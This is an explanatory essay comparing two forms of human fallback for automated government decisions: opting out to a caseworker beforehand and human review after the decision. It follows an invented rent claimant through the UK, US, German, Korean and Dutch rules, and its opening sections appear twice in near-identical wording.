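# Human handling on request or appeal afterwards: two forms of human fallback for automated government decisions

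## What it means to have a person handle a case, before or after an automated decision

Human fallback lets people reach a human official when a government agency automates its decisions. Agencies that pay benefits, assess taxes or issue permits handle huge numbers of similar cases, and software can settle many of them from start to finish. Fallback takes two main forms. In the first, a person asks at the outset for an official to decide the case instead of the software. In the second, the software decides the case, and an official looks at the result only if the person objects. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, surveyed European and American law and found no precise definition of such a right, which could operate as "a complete opt-out, or a right to an appeal".

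Having an official handle a case from the start may require very different things of an agency than having one review an automated decision afterwards, though some lawmakers have treated the two as interchangeable. An official who takes a case from the beginning has to know how to do the whole job. Whether a reviewer needs to know it too depends on what the review consists of, which varies widely.

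### One claim, two places to find a person

Marta, an invented claimant, is a kitchen worker who earns €1,200 every four weeks. In April she applies online for help with her rent. The agency's system runs a data match, comparing her answers with wage records from the tax authority. She was paid on 1 and 29 March, so the records show €2,400 for the month before her claim, although her pay averages €1,300 a month over the year. The system then applies a rule that nobody with a monthly income above €1,800 qualifies, records a refusal and sends her a notice. Her refusal is an adverse decision, a term that also covers decisions that reduce or end a payment or impose a debt or penalty.

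Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London's councils, divides this sequence slightly differently, into processing personal data, profiling, and deciding. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their reliability or economic situation. Marta's agency might also do this, with a model that scores each claim for fraud risk, but it doesn't have to. Automated decision-making (ADM) can be quite crude, and *What is ADM?*, a guide from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explains that it need not involve artificial intelligence or complex algorithms.

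Whether a rule or a model produced a decision can still matter legally. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on the UK's main data protection law, a system that only applies a simple rule set by a human may not be making a decision of its own. The regulator's example is a business that chooses in advance which payment cards to accept. A benefits system that uses profiling to work out entitlement, however, does make decisions. Marta's refusal could arguably fit either category. The wider definition of an automated decision is more useful for comparing fallback routes because it covers any decision about a person made without meaningful human involvement, whether by a fixed rule or a statistical model.

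Marta can ask for a person to handle her case at two points. She can request it before the decision, when she applies or at the latest before the system checks her income against the limit. She can also appeal to a person once she receives notice of the decision.

### The opt-out and the many kinds of review

An opt-out to human processing is a right to have a caseworker decide the case instead of the automated system, exercised before the automated decision is made. A caseworker is an official who can take a case from application to decision, gathering facts, applying the rules and using discretion. Suppose the rent scheme lets officials average a claimant's pay when a single month's figure is misleading. A caseworker with Marta's form would ask how often her employer pays her, look at the payslips, and decide whether to average.

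Post-decision review is any process in which a person re-examines an automated decision after it is issued. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) provides both a right to contest an automated decision and a right to human intervention. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter and colleagues (2017) identified a possible gap between these rights. If people can use the first without the second, an organisation could answer a challenge with another automated decision, with no person reviewing the case. The system would then apply the same rule to the same wage record and refuse Marta again.

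Reviews by people differ mostly in depth. An appeal is a formal review that can change the outcome. The deepest kind of review is full merits review, in which the reviewer decides the whole case again. In Australia, the Administrative Review Council's *What decisions should be subject to merit review?* (1999) describes this as someone other than the first decision-maker reconsidering the facts, law and policy and reaching the "correct and preferable" decision. "Correct" means lawful, and "preferable" means the best choice on the facts where the law permits several. The Merit Protection Commissioner's *Reviewing the merits of a case* says reviewers can in many cases consider new evidence and later events, so they may replace a decision that was right when it was made. For a payment from Centrelink, Australia's benefits agency, the Tasmanian Legal Handbook's *Merits Review* describes a reviewer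 weighing the applicant's financial and domestic circumstances just as the first officer did.

The Administrative Review Council regards some decisions as unsuitable for merits review because the statute dictates the result once certain facts exist. If people dispute those facts, a reviewer can check only the facts. Rules of this type are probably also the easiest to program, so a human reviewer may have little to decide in the cases that are easiest to automate.

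## What it means to have a person handle a case, before or after an automated decision

Human fallback lets people reach a human official when a government agency automates its decisions. Agencies that pay benefits, assess taxes or issue permits handle huge numbers of similar cases, and software can settle many of them from start to finish. Fallback takes two main forms. In the first, a person asks at the outset for an official to decide the case instead of the software. In the second, the software decides, and an official reviews the result only if the person objects. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) surveys European and American law and finds no precise definition of such a right, which could operate as "a complete opt-out, or a right to an appeal".

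Human handling on request and human review on appeal may require very different things of an agency, though some lawmakers have treated them as interchangeable. An official who takes a case from the beginning has to know how to do the whole job. An official who reviews a finished decision may not need to, depending on what the review involves, and "review" can mean many different things.

### One claim, two places to find a person

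Marta, an invented claimant, is a kitchen worker who earns €1,200 every four weeks. In April she applies online for help with her rent. The agency's system runs a data match, comparing her answers with wage records from the tax authority. She was paid on 1 and 29 March, so the records show €2,400 for the month before her claim, although her pay averages €1,300 a month over the year. The system then applies a rule that nobody with a monthly income above €1,800 qualifies, refuses her claim and sends her a notice. The refusal is an adverse decision, a term that also covers decisions to reduce or end a payment or to impose a debt or penalty.

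Lawyers divide this sequence slightly differently. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London's councils, has three stages: processing personal data, profiling, and deciding. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their reliability or economic situation. Marta's agency might also do this, with a model that scores each claim for fraud risk, but it doesn't have to. Automated decision-making (ADM) can be quite crude, and it need not involve artificial intelligence or complex algorithms, according to *What is ADM?*, a guide from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator.

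Whether a rule or a model produced the result can still matter legally. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on the UK's main data protection law, a system that only applies a simple rule made by people may not be making a decision itself. The regulator's example is a business that chooses in advance which payment cards to accept. A benefits system that works out entitlement by profiling does make decisions. Marta's refusal could arguably belong in either category. A broader definition is more useful for comparing fallback routes. It counts any decision about a person made without meaningful human involvement as automated, whether a fixed rule or a statistical model produced it.

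Marta can seek a person to handle her case at two points. The first is before the decision, when she applies or at the latest before the system checks her income against the limit. The second is after the decision, once the notice arrives.

### The opt-out and the many kinds of review

An opt-out to human processing is a right to choose, before an automated decision is made, to have a caseworker decide the case instead. A caseworker is an official who can take a case from application to decision, gathering facts, applying the rules and using discretion. Suppose the rent scheme lets officials average a claimant's pay when a single month's figure is misleading. A caseworker with Marta's form would ask how often her employer pays her, look at the payslips, and decide whether to average her pay.

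Post-decision review is any process in which a person looks again at an automated decision after it has been issued. The definition specifies a person because an organisation could otherwise answer a challenge with another automated decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter et al., 2017) points out that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) may allow this if people can use its right to contest an automated decision separately from its right to human intervention. In Marta's case, the system would apply the same rule to the same wage record and refuse her again.

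Reviews by people differ mostly in depth. An appeal is a formal review that can change the outcome. The deepest is full merits review, in which the reviewer decides the whole case again. The Administrative Review Council, an Australian advisory body, explains in its guidelines *What decisions should be subject to merit review?* (1999) that someone other than the first decision-maker reconsiders the facts, law and policy and reaches the "correct and preferable" decision, meaning one that is lawful and, where the law permits several, the best choice on the facts. Reviewers can often consider fresh evidence and later events, so they may replace a decision that was right at the time, according to the Merit Protection Commissioner's *Reviewing the merits of a case*. For a payment from Centrelink, Australia's benefits agency, the Tasmanian Legal Handbook's *Merits Review* describes a reviewer weighing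 the applicant's financial and domestic circumstances just as the first officer did.

The Administrative Review Council regards some decisions as unsuitable for merits review because the statute dictates the result once certain facts exist. If someone disputes those facts, a reviewer can only check them. This limit matters for automated agencies because rules of this type are also the easiest to program. Without the averaging power, even a full merits review of Marta's claim could only confirm that she received €2,400 in March.

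The most limited form of human handling is the complaints function, a small unit that receives objections, checks for data or process errors, and passes on or closes the case but cannot decide it anew. Under the *Complaints procedure* of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, people can complain about mistakes, unreasonable delays or poor treatment. A claimant who thinks the decision itself is wrong has to use a separate procedure because, according to the House of Commons Library, they "cannot change the decision by making a complaint". The Independent Case Examiner, who takes complaints after the department's final response, also cannot deal with entitlement decisions that carry review or appeal rights.

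British claimants have both routes, but people's entitlements are less clear when a law requires "review" without saying how thorough it must be. Huq asked whether meaningful review under the GDPR involves reconsidering the decision on its merits or only checking it for procedural and technical regularity. The answer could decide whether Marta gets several months' help with the rent. A check for regularity would find nothing wrong, because her wage record is accurate, the system used the right limit, and the notice reached the right address.

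A fresh decision on request is a hybrid of the two forms. The claimant waits for the automated result, then asks the agency to set it aside and decide again by ordinary means. The request comes after the automated decision, as in an appeal, but the agency has to do the work of a first decision.

### Sign-offs, phone lines and bans

An official can sign off every decision without providing a human fallback. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada for a tool that would analyze hearing transcripts and evidence in unemployment cases and recommend a ruling, which a human referee would sign or revise. The tool was meant to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes, which would leave the referee little time to work through the evidence. Wagner, in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, uses the term "quasi-automation" for the extreme case, in which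 people serve as a rubber stamp in an otherwise fully automated system.

The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) distinguishes human involvement from human intervention. Involvement happens while a decision is being made and determines whether it counts as automated. Intervention happens afterwards, when a person asks for a review, which is a right under the UK's safeguards for automated decisions. For involvement to be meaningful, the ICO expects an official with suitable training and the authority to change the outcome to consider the relevant data in every case before the decision takes effect. Spot checks, data entry and designing the system don't qualify. Marta has not asked for human involvement or a review. The refusal would count as a human decision if an official opened her payslips and could average her pay, but not if the official just clicked "approve".

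Huq argues that because people design, train and maintain every machine-learning tool, a right to human involvement in a decision would be meaningless unless it required human judgment after the tool had classified a particular person. Matthew Thomas and Katie Miller, academics quoted in *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), argue that the right to human review should apply whenever AI assisted a decision, even if a human made the final decision.

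A person who answers the phone may have no power to decide or change a case. In the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the main US food benefit, states may use contract staff in call centres. A memo from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) allows these staff, with federal approval, to tell callers the status of an application, the date of a payment or whether documents have arrived. They may not alter a case, and USDA policy leaves the interview and the eligibility decision to "merit personnel", the states' own civil servants. Marta might reach a call centre worker within a minute but learn only that the agency has refused her claim.

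*The right to human decision* (2026) lists a right to exclude machines entirely from particular kinds of decisions, alongside contesting and opting out. Such a ban needs no request, so it also covers people who would never have thought to ask. SNAP comes close to a ban because, the USDA states, the law requires merit personnel to conduct certification interviews and make final eligibility decisions. But there is some flexibility. USDA (2025) does not prohibit states from substantially increasing their reliance on automated systems for work that merit staff used to do, but requires them to report it as a "major change". In another memo, the USDA invited states to propose trials of non-merit staff for certification work. Under a complete ban, the agency would need caseworkers for its entire caseload, so the puzzle about fallback staffing would hardly arise.

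### A text that asked for both

In 2022 the White House published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of non-binding principles now available only as an archived document. One principle, "human alternatives, consideration, and fallback", covers both points in Marta's case. Under it, people should be able to opt out of an automated system and use a human alternative "where appropriate". They should also have timely human consideration and a remedy if the system fails, makes an error or produces a result they want to contest. The principle includes both protections rather than offering one as a substitute for the other. Pasquale (2021), in *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI*, had similarly listed a judgment by a human decision-maker and the ability to appeal as separate core features of due process.

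Two of the White House examples show why someone might want both forms of human fallback. Colorado required applicants for unemployment benefits to verify their identity with a smartphone, with no human option readily available, and many never reached a decision they could appeal. Elsewhere, a fraud detection system wrongly flagged unemployment claims, and people had wages withheld with no chance of human review. An opt-out at the application stage might not have helped them, because the error came in a later check.

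The opt-out half of the principle calls for timely "human-driven processes" but does not describe who would run them. Staffing is mentioned explicitly only in the half on consideration and fallback, which says that these should be more available when the stakes are higher and that agencies should maintain the process for as long as the automated system runs. Training also centres on the automated system, covering how to interpret its outputs and how to counter automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. The principle does not explicitly say that a reviewer should be able to decide a benefit claim without the machine. The drafters may have assumed that such people would be available, since they noted that paper and phone processes for government benefits were generally still in place. Federal agencies received their own opt-out clause in 2024.

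### What a caseworker can do that a complaints clerk cannot

A complaints clerk who reviews Marta's file can confirm that the wage figure matches the tax record and that the notice went out on time. If the system had used another Marta's wages, the clerk could catch the mistake, which would help her. Here the clerk finds no error and either closes the case or, if the agency still employs someone with the power to decide it, passes it to that person.

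A caseworker starts from the claim and could decide it without the automated system. That requires the authority to approve the claim, as well as knowing that pay frequency matters, which documents would prove it, and how far the averaging power extends. FRAC, an advocacy group, says in its fact sheet *SNAP Merit Staff Preserve Program Integrity* that the SNAP staff who guide applicants, interview them and make the final decisions receive extensive training first. A clerk who compares outputs with records all day gets little practice in any of this.

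The number of caseworkers an agency needs for fallback depends partly on take-up, the share of entitled people who use a route, and partly on how much of the case the law requires an official to redo. In principle, an agency could offer an opt-out that almost nobody uses, or an appeal that thousands use but that reopens very little of each case. Which of the two forms requires an agency to keep staff who could have decided Marta's claim from a blank form, and which can it satisfy with a small complaints team?

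## How an opt-out to human processing works

An opt-out to human processing works only if the request arrives before the software decides and someone is available to take the case. Marta's agency would have to tell her that software was about to assess her claim, accept her request for a caseworker and keep her claim out of the automated run. A caseworker would then spend perhaps an hour on a claim the software could assess in seconds.

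*Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024) required US federal agencies, where practicable, to let people "conveniently opt-out from the AI functionality in favor of a human alternative". Shalanda Young issued the memorandum, M-24-10, as director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House. OMB replaced it in 2025, but the opt-out clause is still a useful example because it covered both how people could reach a human and how an agency could avoid offering one.

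### From notice to decision

The process starts with notice, since Marta can't opt out of a system she has never heard of. Her agency needs an up-to-date list of the decisions its software makes, an employee to maintain it, and a record of what each applicant saw and when. M-24-10 required agencies to describe their AI systems in plain language in a public inventory, and to give "reasonable and timely notice" to people a system was likely to affect. Agencies had to notify people once AI had produced an adverse decision about them, but under a footnote they only "should" give notice before a significant action, "wherever feasible". Under such a rule, Marta might first learn of the software from her refusal letter, when it is too late to opt out.

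Next, Marta makes the request. The agency needs a box on the form, staff who can take the same request by phone or at a counter, and a time stamp that shows whether the request came before the decision. M-24-10 called for a "prominent, readily available, and accessible" mechanism, which is hard to test. South Korea's *Personal Information Protection Act* sets a more exact standard. Making a request about personal data, including refusing an automated decision, must be no more difficult than the procedure the organisation used to collect the data. Under that standard, an agency that took Marta's claim on a web page could not make her post a letter to opt out.

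Marta's claim then has to leave the automated queue. The agency needs a marker on the case that stops the software from deciding it, and technical staff who can confirm that the marker works. The log should show when the request arrived, when the marker took effect and which automated steps had already run. If the software refuses claims seconds after people press "submit", the opt-out box has to come before that button. An agency that processes claims in an overnight batch can accept the request a few hours later. Some automation will probably continue after the opt-out, because a caseworker also needs her wage record, so the agency has to separate fetching data from judging the claim.

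Fact-finding costs the most. The caseworker reads the form, notices two paydays in one month, asks Marta for payslips and may contact her employer. The agency needs people who know the rent scheme well enough to see what is missing from a file, and a supervisor who can answer their questions and cover when they are ill. The file should record what the caseworker asked and what came back, or nobody will be able to tell later whether a person really looked into the claim.

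To decide the claim, the caseworker needs the legal power to grant it and software that will accept the decision. Agencies could easily overlook the software. If the payment system rejects anyone with a recorded monthly income above €1,800, a caseworker with the power to average Marta's pay still can't get her paid until someone builds an override. The record should also contain the caseworker's written reasons, including why averaging was or wasn't appropriate.

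The M-24-10 clause did not tell agencies how much of the software's output the caseworker could see after an opt-out. If Marta opted out in time, the software will not have produced a decision, but there may be a fraud score or a suggested result from a partial run. The clause's wording, opting out "from the AI functionality", suggests that the caseworker should not rely on the AI's conclusion, though an agency could have read it as ruling out only a final decision by AI. A cautious agency would show the caseworker Marta's wage record but withhold any score or suggestion until the caseworker had entered a provisional decision. It would also log who opened each item and in what order.

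### Who fell outside the American clause

The opt-out applied to "rights-impacting AI", meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, such as whether they can get a government service. The memorandum's definition of AI excluded systems that only follow human-defined rules. USDA (2024) made the same distinction in its framework for the state and local agencies that run its nutrition programmes.

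The opt-out requirement would not have covered Marta's refusal, because the software that refused her applied a fixed income limit and so would not have counted as AI. A model that scored her claim for fraud risk would have counted, but agencies did not have to offer an opt-out from AI used solely to prevent, detect or investigate fraud. That exemption would not have applied to a model that also helped set the amount of a benefit, and it did not override any other federal guidance that required an alternative to biometric identity checks.

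Fraud detection is exempt from the opt-out because anyone planning a false claim would ask to skip the check. But the exemption also covers honest people whom the model flags by mistake, and they have to rely on whatever review follows.

M-24-10 was an instruction to federal agencies and, by its own terms, created no rights for the public. If an agency ignored the opt-out clause, the person affected could complain but could not use the memorandum to demand a caseworker. Federal agencies also did not have to impose its practices on the bodies they fund, so it did not cover the many benefits that states run with federal money.

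Even where the clause applied, it did not distinguish between very different kinds of "human alternative". A fact sheet that accompanied the memorandum gave the example of air travellers who decline facial recognition at airport security. Instead, an officer compares their face with an identity document, which takes a few seconds. For a disability claim, the alternative would have to be a trained caseworker who knows benefits law. The memorandum's training rules concerned the people who operate the AI, who had to learn to interpret its output and resist automation bias.

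### Claiming hardship after the caseworkers have gone

Each agency had to appoint a chief AI officer, who could waive any of the memorandum's minimum practices for a particular system. This required a written finding, from a risk assessment, that following the practice would on balance leave people's safety or rights less secure, or would be an "unacceptable impediment" to the agency's essential work. The opt-out clause added two grounds that look easier to meet. The officer could waive the opt-out if a human alternative would make the service less fair, or if it would impose "undue hardship on the agency". (The clause cites the paragraph on deadline extensions as the source of this power, apparently a drafting slip, since waivers are in the next paragraph.)

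The fairness ground matters because caseworkers have prejudices too. If they refused one ethnic group more often than the software did, sending people to them could do harm. But if an agency stopped training its caseworkers, their decisions would probably become more erratic, and the agency could then cite those decisions as evidence that the software was fairer.

An agency can create its own hardship in the same way. Suppose it has 60 caseworkers when it buys an automated system. It could assign two of them to people who opt out, for the cost of two salaries. Instead it lets the software decide nearly everything, dismisses the caseworkers over the next two years and closes the training course. If a claimant then asks for a human, the agency would have to recruit, write new training material, find someone who still knows the scheme well enough to teach it, and pay the recruits for months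 before they could decide much, all for what might be a handful of requests. The chief AI officer could then truthfully write that the opt-out would be a serious hardship.

The clause did not define undue hardship or exclude hardship that the agency itself had caused. The words "where practicable" may have given agencies an even easier way to avoid offering an opt-out. An opt-out that nobody can staff is arguably not practicable, and an agency that took this view might have thought it needed no waiver. It still had to document how it was implementing the memorandum's practices.

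However, agencies had to "provide and maintain" the opt-out, and an agency that dismisses every caseworker has arguably not maintained one. A strict reader could also say that hardship an agency causes itself is never "undue". The waiver process was also fairly demanding. The chief AI officer could not delegate the decision, had to send OMB the justification and evidence within 30 days, and had to reassess the waiver if conditions changed significantly. The agency then had to certify each year that the waiver was still valid and, where the law allowed, publish a summary of its reasons.

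Consultation might have helped more because it came earlier. The World Privacy Forum (2024) highlighted a requirement that agencies consult affected communities on matters including opt-out procedures. Agencies had to do this before they began using a system, when they would probably still have had their caseworkers. Claimants' groups could have asked what would happen to those caseworkers. But agencies only had to take the communities' views into account.

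An interviewee on Federal News Network saw "a lot of good" in the memorandum but warned that agencies could exempt themselves from its safeguards in two main ways, one of which was waivers. A tighter waiver clause for the opt-out would have measured hardship against the staff an agency had before it automated. An agency that never had enough caseworkers could then have used the waiver, but not one that had dismissed them.

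### A text box on a German tax return

In Germany the opt-out is part of the tax return. Section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code lets tax offices assess tax fully automatically only if there is no reason for an official to process the case personally. Section 150(7) requires any return that could be assessed this way to include a section or data field where taxpayers can enter information that they think is such a reason. If a taxpayer enters anything there, the return goes to an official.

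To opt out, the taxpayer might write a sentence about an unusual expense. She doesn't have to prove that it deserves an official's attention, because the test is whether she thinks it does, and neither section has a hardship exception. She can't miss the deadline, because she submits the request with her return. The drawback is that she has to make the request before she knows how the software will assess her figures.

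The taxpayer also has to check the data that employers and other bodies send to the tax office, because they count as her own unless she enters something different. A rent agency with the same rule would have treated the €2,400 as Marta's own statement of her income. But if it also offered the text field, she could have written that her employer pays her every four weeks and that two paydays fell in March. A caseworker would then have had this crucial fact before opening any payslips.

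Tax authorities must investigate the facts of a case themselves and consider everything relevant, including whatever favours the taxpayer, according to a research paper from the Bundestag (2026), Germany's parliament. The official who receives the return therefore has to do more than read the text box. Kube (2021), in *Steuer 4.0*, says officials often have less than 20 minutes to check an employee's return. An official could read Marta's payslips in that time, but perhaps not chase a missing one.

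German tax offices also use risk-management software to pick out returns for officials to check, so returns with text entries join work that the offices have to staff anyway. This may protect the opt-out better than the wording of the statute does. In a year when few people opt out, a government looking for savings can more easily cut a team that handles only opt-outs than officials who have plenty of other returns to check.

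### South Korea's right to refuse

South Korea added Article 37-2 to the *Personal Information Protection Act* in March 2023. The article lets people refuse a decision by a completely automated system if the decision significantly affects their rights or duties. The organisation must then stop applying the decision or take other measures, such as having a person process the case again, unless it has a compelling reason not to. Because this right applies to a decision the system has already made, it is closer to a fresh decision on request than to an opt-out.

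The organisation's choice of measure matters. Someone facing an automated penalty would benefit if the organisation dropped it. But an applicant with an automated refusal gains little if the organisation merely stops applying it, because she still has no approval. She needs a person to process the application again.

The right to refuse does not apply where the organisation relied on the person's consent, a contract or a legal requirement. In September 2024 the country's data protection regulator issued a notice that included criteria for restricting the right, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's guide *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making*.

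Article 37-2 excludes "automatic dispositions" by administrative authorities. These are decisions in individual cases, such as refusing a permit, that an agency makes by fully automated means under Article 20 of the Framework Act on Administration. A Korean might be able to refuse a company's automated decision, but would have to challenge an agency's through the ordinary remedies against government decisions.

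There is some logic to this, because Article 20 allows full automation only where a statute provides for it and the agency has no discretion, so a caseworker may have little to add. But a caseworker could still discover that a wage record belongs to someone else, even if the rule leaves no choice once the record is correct. In Marta's case, the restriction on discretion might have helped more than a right to refuse. Her rent scheme lets officials average a claimant's pay, so a Korean agency probably could not have fully automated the decision.

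### How an agency can hollow out an opt-out

An agency can, sometimes without meaning to, offer an opt-out that looks adequate but is nearly useless in practice. The simplest way to do this is to hide it. Marta's agency could mention the opt-out on page four of a privacy policy, or put it behind a link labelled "other options". Its records would show that every applicant had received notice, but hardly anyone would opt out, and managers could cite the low numbers as proof that claimants don't want caseworkers. The German field may have a milder version of this problem, since a taxpayer could mistake it for an ordinary comments box and leave it blank.

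A slow queue also deters people from opting out. If the software answers in a minute and a caseworker takes eight weeks, Marta has to choose between a quick refusal and a late approval, with her rent due in the meantime. Many people in her position would choose the software. An agency can cause this without planning to, simply by assigning too few caseworkers. In M-24-10, Young required "timely" human consideration for people who contested an AI's effects on them, but not for people who opted out. The opt-out clause did tell agencies to try to ensure that opting out did not impose "discriminatory burdens" on access to a service, which might have covered a slow queue if, say, disabled claimants used it most. Korean organisations have 30 days to respond to a refusal and can extend that twice, by up to 30 days each time. This limits the wait to 90 days, which is still long for someone who needs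 help with the rent.

The agency could remove much of the deterrent to opting out by giving the human and automated queues the same deadline, or by backdating payments to the day of the claim. Backdating would not help a tenant whose landlord won't wait for the rent. Publishing both waiting times would at least let applicants compare them before choosing.

Human processing can also fail after Marta's case reaches a caseworker. Suppose the software has already produced a result, because the hold on her case came too late or the agency ran the software anyway "for information". The caseworker opens the file, sees "refuse: income over limit" at the top of the screen, and has 30 more files to close that day. The quickest course is to check the figure against the wage record and enter the same result. The agency would count this as a human decision, although the caseworker only rubber-stamped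 the software's result, which Wagner called quasi-automation.

An auditor would find such copying hard to spot from the outcomes alone, because caseworkers who always agree with the software may be copying it or may be applying a rule that allows only one answer. The case files are better evidence. They show how long the caseworker had each one open, whether anyone contacted the claimant, and whether the decision relied on anything that wasn't already in the database. In Marta's case, the auditor could look for payslips. If the agency counts a decision as human even when the file has no payslips, it can staff its opt-out with clerks who have never learned how to average a claimant's pay.

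## How human review after an automated decision works

Post-decision review lets an agency automate the decision on every claim and use staff only when people object. The software refused Marta's rent claim because two paydays fell in March, and she wants a person to review the refusal. Countries differ in how much of a claim the reviewer can reopen.

### From the refusal letter to a reviewer

The process starts with the letter to Marta, which should state that software made the decision. A French agency that decides by algorithm alone must say so in the decision, and the Conseil constitutionnel (2018), France's constitutional court, treated this statement as a condition of allowing such decisions. Without it, people often can't tell that a decision was automated. *Algorithmes, systèmes d'IA et services publics* (2024), a report by the Défenseur des droits, France's public ombudsman, notes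 that the ombudsman receives few complaints about algorithms. People contest the result more than the process because they can't directly see the automation or any bias in it.

Marta would probably write "I don't earn that much" without mentioning software. An agency that reserved human review for people who expressly objected to automation would deny her a review. In its draft guidance on safeguards, the ICO accepts that anyone who challenges a decision may in practice be using all their rights at once.

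The letter also has to explain the result. "Income above the limit" would leave Marta guessing, but if the letter listed wages of €2,400 paid on 1 and 29 March, she could quickly spot the problem. The British draft calls for this sort of detail about the particular decision, not a repeat of the general privacy notice. Its example of a refused loan includes the period the data covered, which is the detail Marta needs. French agencies must be able to explain how they applied an algorithm to a particular person, but people have to ask for the algorithm's main characteristics. In an empirical study, *L'ineffectivité du droit d'accès à l'information sur les algorithmes*, Ducros, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) judged the French right to such information ineffective.

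Marta would then have one month to object to a German tax assessment, 30 days to request rectification in Finland, or six weeks to object in the Netherlands. That is not long to find old payslips and perhaps an adviser. The agency's deadline matters as much when rent is due. Under the British draft, organisations have one month to act on a request and can take two more months if it is complex or the person has made several requests. A Dutch authority normally has six weeks from the end of the objection period, or twelve if an advisory committee hears the case, and can add another six. A Dutch objector could wait more than five months after the original decision.

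What an objection must contain also affects who reaches human review. A German tax objection is valid without reasons. A Dutch objection must state grounds, but the authority must give the objector a chance to add them before rejecting the objection for lacking them. Marta may not yet know what the software did, so the German rule would suit her better.

Someone at the agency then sorts the objections, and this can settle the outcome. If the intake clerk checks only whether the wage record matches the tax authority's, Marta's file closes there, whatever powers the reviewers have. Under Dutch law, an official who took the original decision on the authority's behalf can't also decide the objection. The authority therefore needs at least two people who know the scheme when a human takes the first decision, but only one when software does.

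To help Marta, the reviewer needs the same evidence, legal power and working payment system as a caseworker who handles an opt-out. If Marta loses, she can normally go on to a court or tribunal, though in Germany and the Netherlands she usually has to complete the objection first. A tribunal that hears evidence and decides entitlement itself may give her a full merits review even if the agency's review was shallow. But the person who can decide her claim then works for the tribunal, and the agency may need only staff who can prepare the file and carry out the ruling.

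Marta gets no help with her rent in the meantime, because a refused applicant has no payment to continue. Someone whose existing payment the software has cut may keep the old amount during the review. Under German administrative law, an objection generally suspends the decision, with many exceptions, including taxes. In the Netherlands, the decision takes effect despite an objection unless a statute provides otherwise or a court grants interim relief. In SNAP, the US food benefit, a household that requests a hearing before a cut takes effect can generally keep its old amount until the ruling, but has to repay the difference if it loses. That risk probably deters some people who would have won.

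### What a complaints team can handle alone

A complaint about service does not reopen any part of the decision. Marta could complain that the agency took six weeks to answer her or that its phone line cut her off, and she might receive an apology, but the refusal would stand. By definition, a complaints function is enough to handle this kind of complaint.

Correcting data goes a little further. The GDPR gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. Suppose the system had credited Marta with another woman's wages. A clerk could replace the record and rerun the claim, and the software would now approve it. Nobody would need to know anything about the rent scheme, so a complaints function is enough here too, if it can order a new run. For mistaken identities and duplicate records this may well be the best remedy, since it is quick and the facts are easy to prove.

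Marta's wage record, however, is accurate. The GDPR also lets people have incomplete data completed, so she could ask the agency to add that her employer pays her every four weeks. If the software has no field for pay frequency, it couldn't use the note in her file and would refuse her again the next time it ran.

A reviewer might instead check the system's output by comparing the input data, the rule and the result. This can uncover faults that no claimant could see. For example, if the legislature had raised the income limit to €1,900 and the agency had forgotten to update the software, one check could help everyone whose income fell between the old and new limits. The ICO wants organisations to track how often reviewers change results, since frequent changes may point to a fault in the system.

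An agency can do these checks without caseworkers if it has a complaints team, an analyst who reads the decision logs, and somebody with the power to replace a wrong result. Statistical models are harder to check, because the analyst can confirm that a fraud model ran properly on the right data and still not know whether the claimant did anything wrong. To find that out, someone has to gather facts that weren't in the model's data. Checking the output wouldn't help Marta either, because it would reveal no error.

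### Deciding the whole case again in Germany and the Netherlands

Section 367(2) of Germany's Fiscal Code requires the tax office to examine the whole matter again when it decides an objection. If a taxpayer objects to the treatment of one expense, the official can reopen other parts of the assessment and increase the tax owed. The official has to warn the taxpayer first and let her respond, and she can avoid the increase by withdrawing the objection.

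The tax remains payable during the review unless the office suspends collection, which it should do on request if there are serious doubts about the assessment or if paying would cause undue hardship. A taxpayer who still disagrees after the review can go to the fiscal court.

Outside tax, the general German objection covers both whether a decision was lawful and whether it was a sensible use of the agency's discretion. The original authority can grant the objection itself. If it doesn't, the case usually goes to the next authority up, which also needs people who can decide such cases. Several German states have abolished this stage for many kinds of decision, so people there go straight to court. The court reviews whether the decision was lawful but doesn't replace the agency's discretion with its own. Abolishing the objection removes a reason for the agency to employ reviewers and the claimant's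 chance to argue that a lawful decision was a poor one.

In the Netherlands, the General Administrative Law Act requires the authority to reconsider a contested decision. If the reconsideration gives reason to, the authority must revoke the decision and, where necessary, replace it. Objectors generally have a right to a hearing, where Marta could bring her payslips and explain the two paydays to someone who could ask about the rest of the year. The authority can skip the hearing in some cases, including when the objection is plainly unfounded. An agency could be tempted to use that exception if its staff see an income of €2,400 against a limit of €1,800 and think there is nothing to discuss.

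A complaints function can't satisfy either country's rules, because someone must be able to establish the facts and issue a new decision. The skill this requires depends on what the agency has automated. Germany's general administrative procedure law, like South Korea's, allows full automation only where another law permits it and the agency has no discretion. Someone reviewing such a decision may need to establish facts but not judge what is fair.

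German tax law also allows the tax authorities to reject all pending objections on a legal question with a single general order once a top court has settled that question against taxpayers. This makes sense when thousands of people have raised the same argument, but it makes the number of objections a poor guide to how many files an official will open.

### A tax bill that the taxpayer can cancel

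US federal taxpayers can have some corrections to their returns withdrawn just by asking by the deadline. When the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) thinks someone owes more than their return shows, it normally has to send a notice of deficiency. The taxpayer then has 90 days to take the dispute to the Tax Court without paying first.

Section 6213 of the Internal Revenue Code gives the IRS a faster procedure for "mathematical or clerical" errors. These include wrong sums, contradictory entries, and a missing or incorrect Social Security number for a child whose parents claim a credit. IRS computers detect many of these errors. The agency changes the amount of tax and sends what tax advisers call a math error notice.

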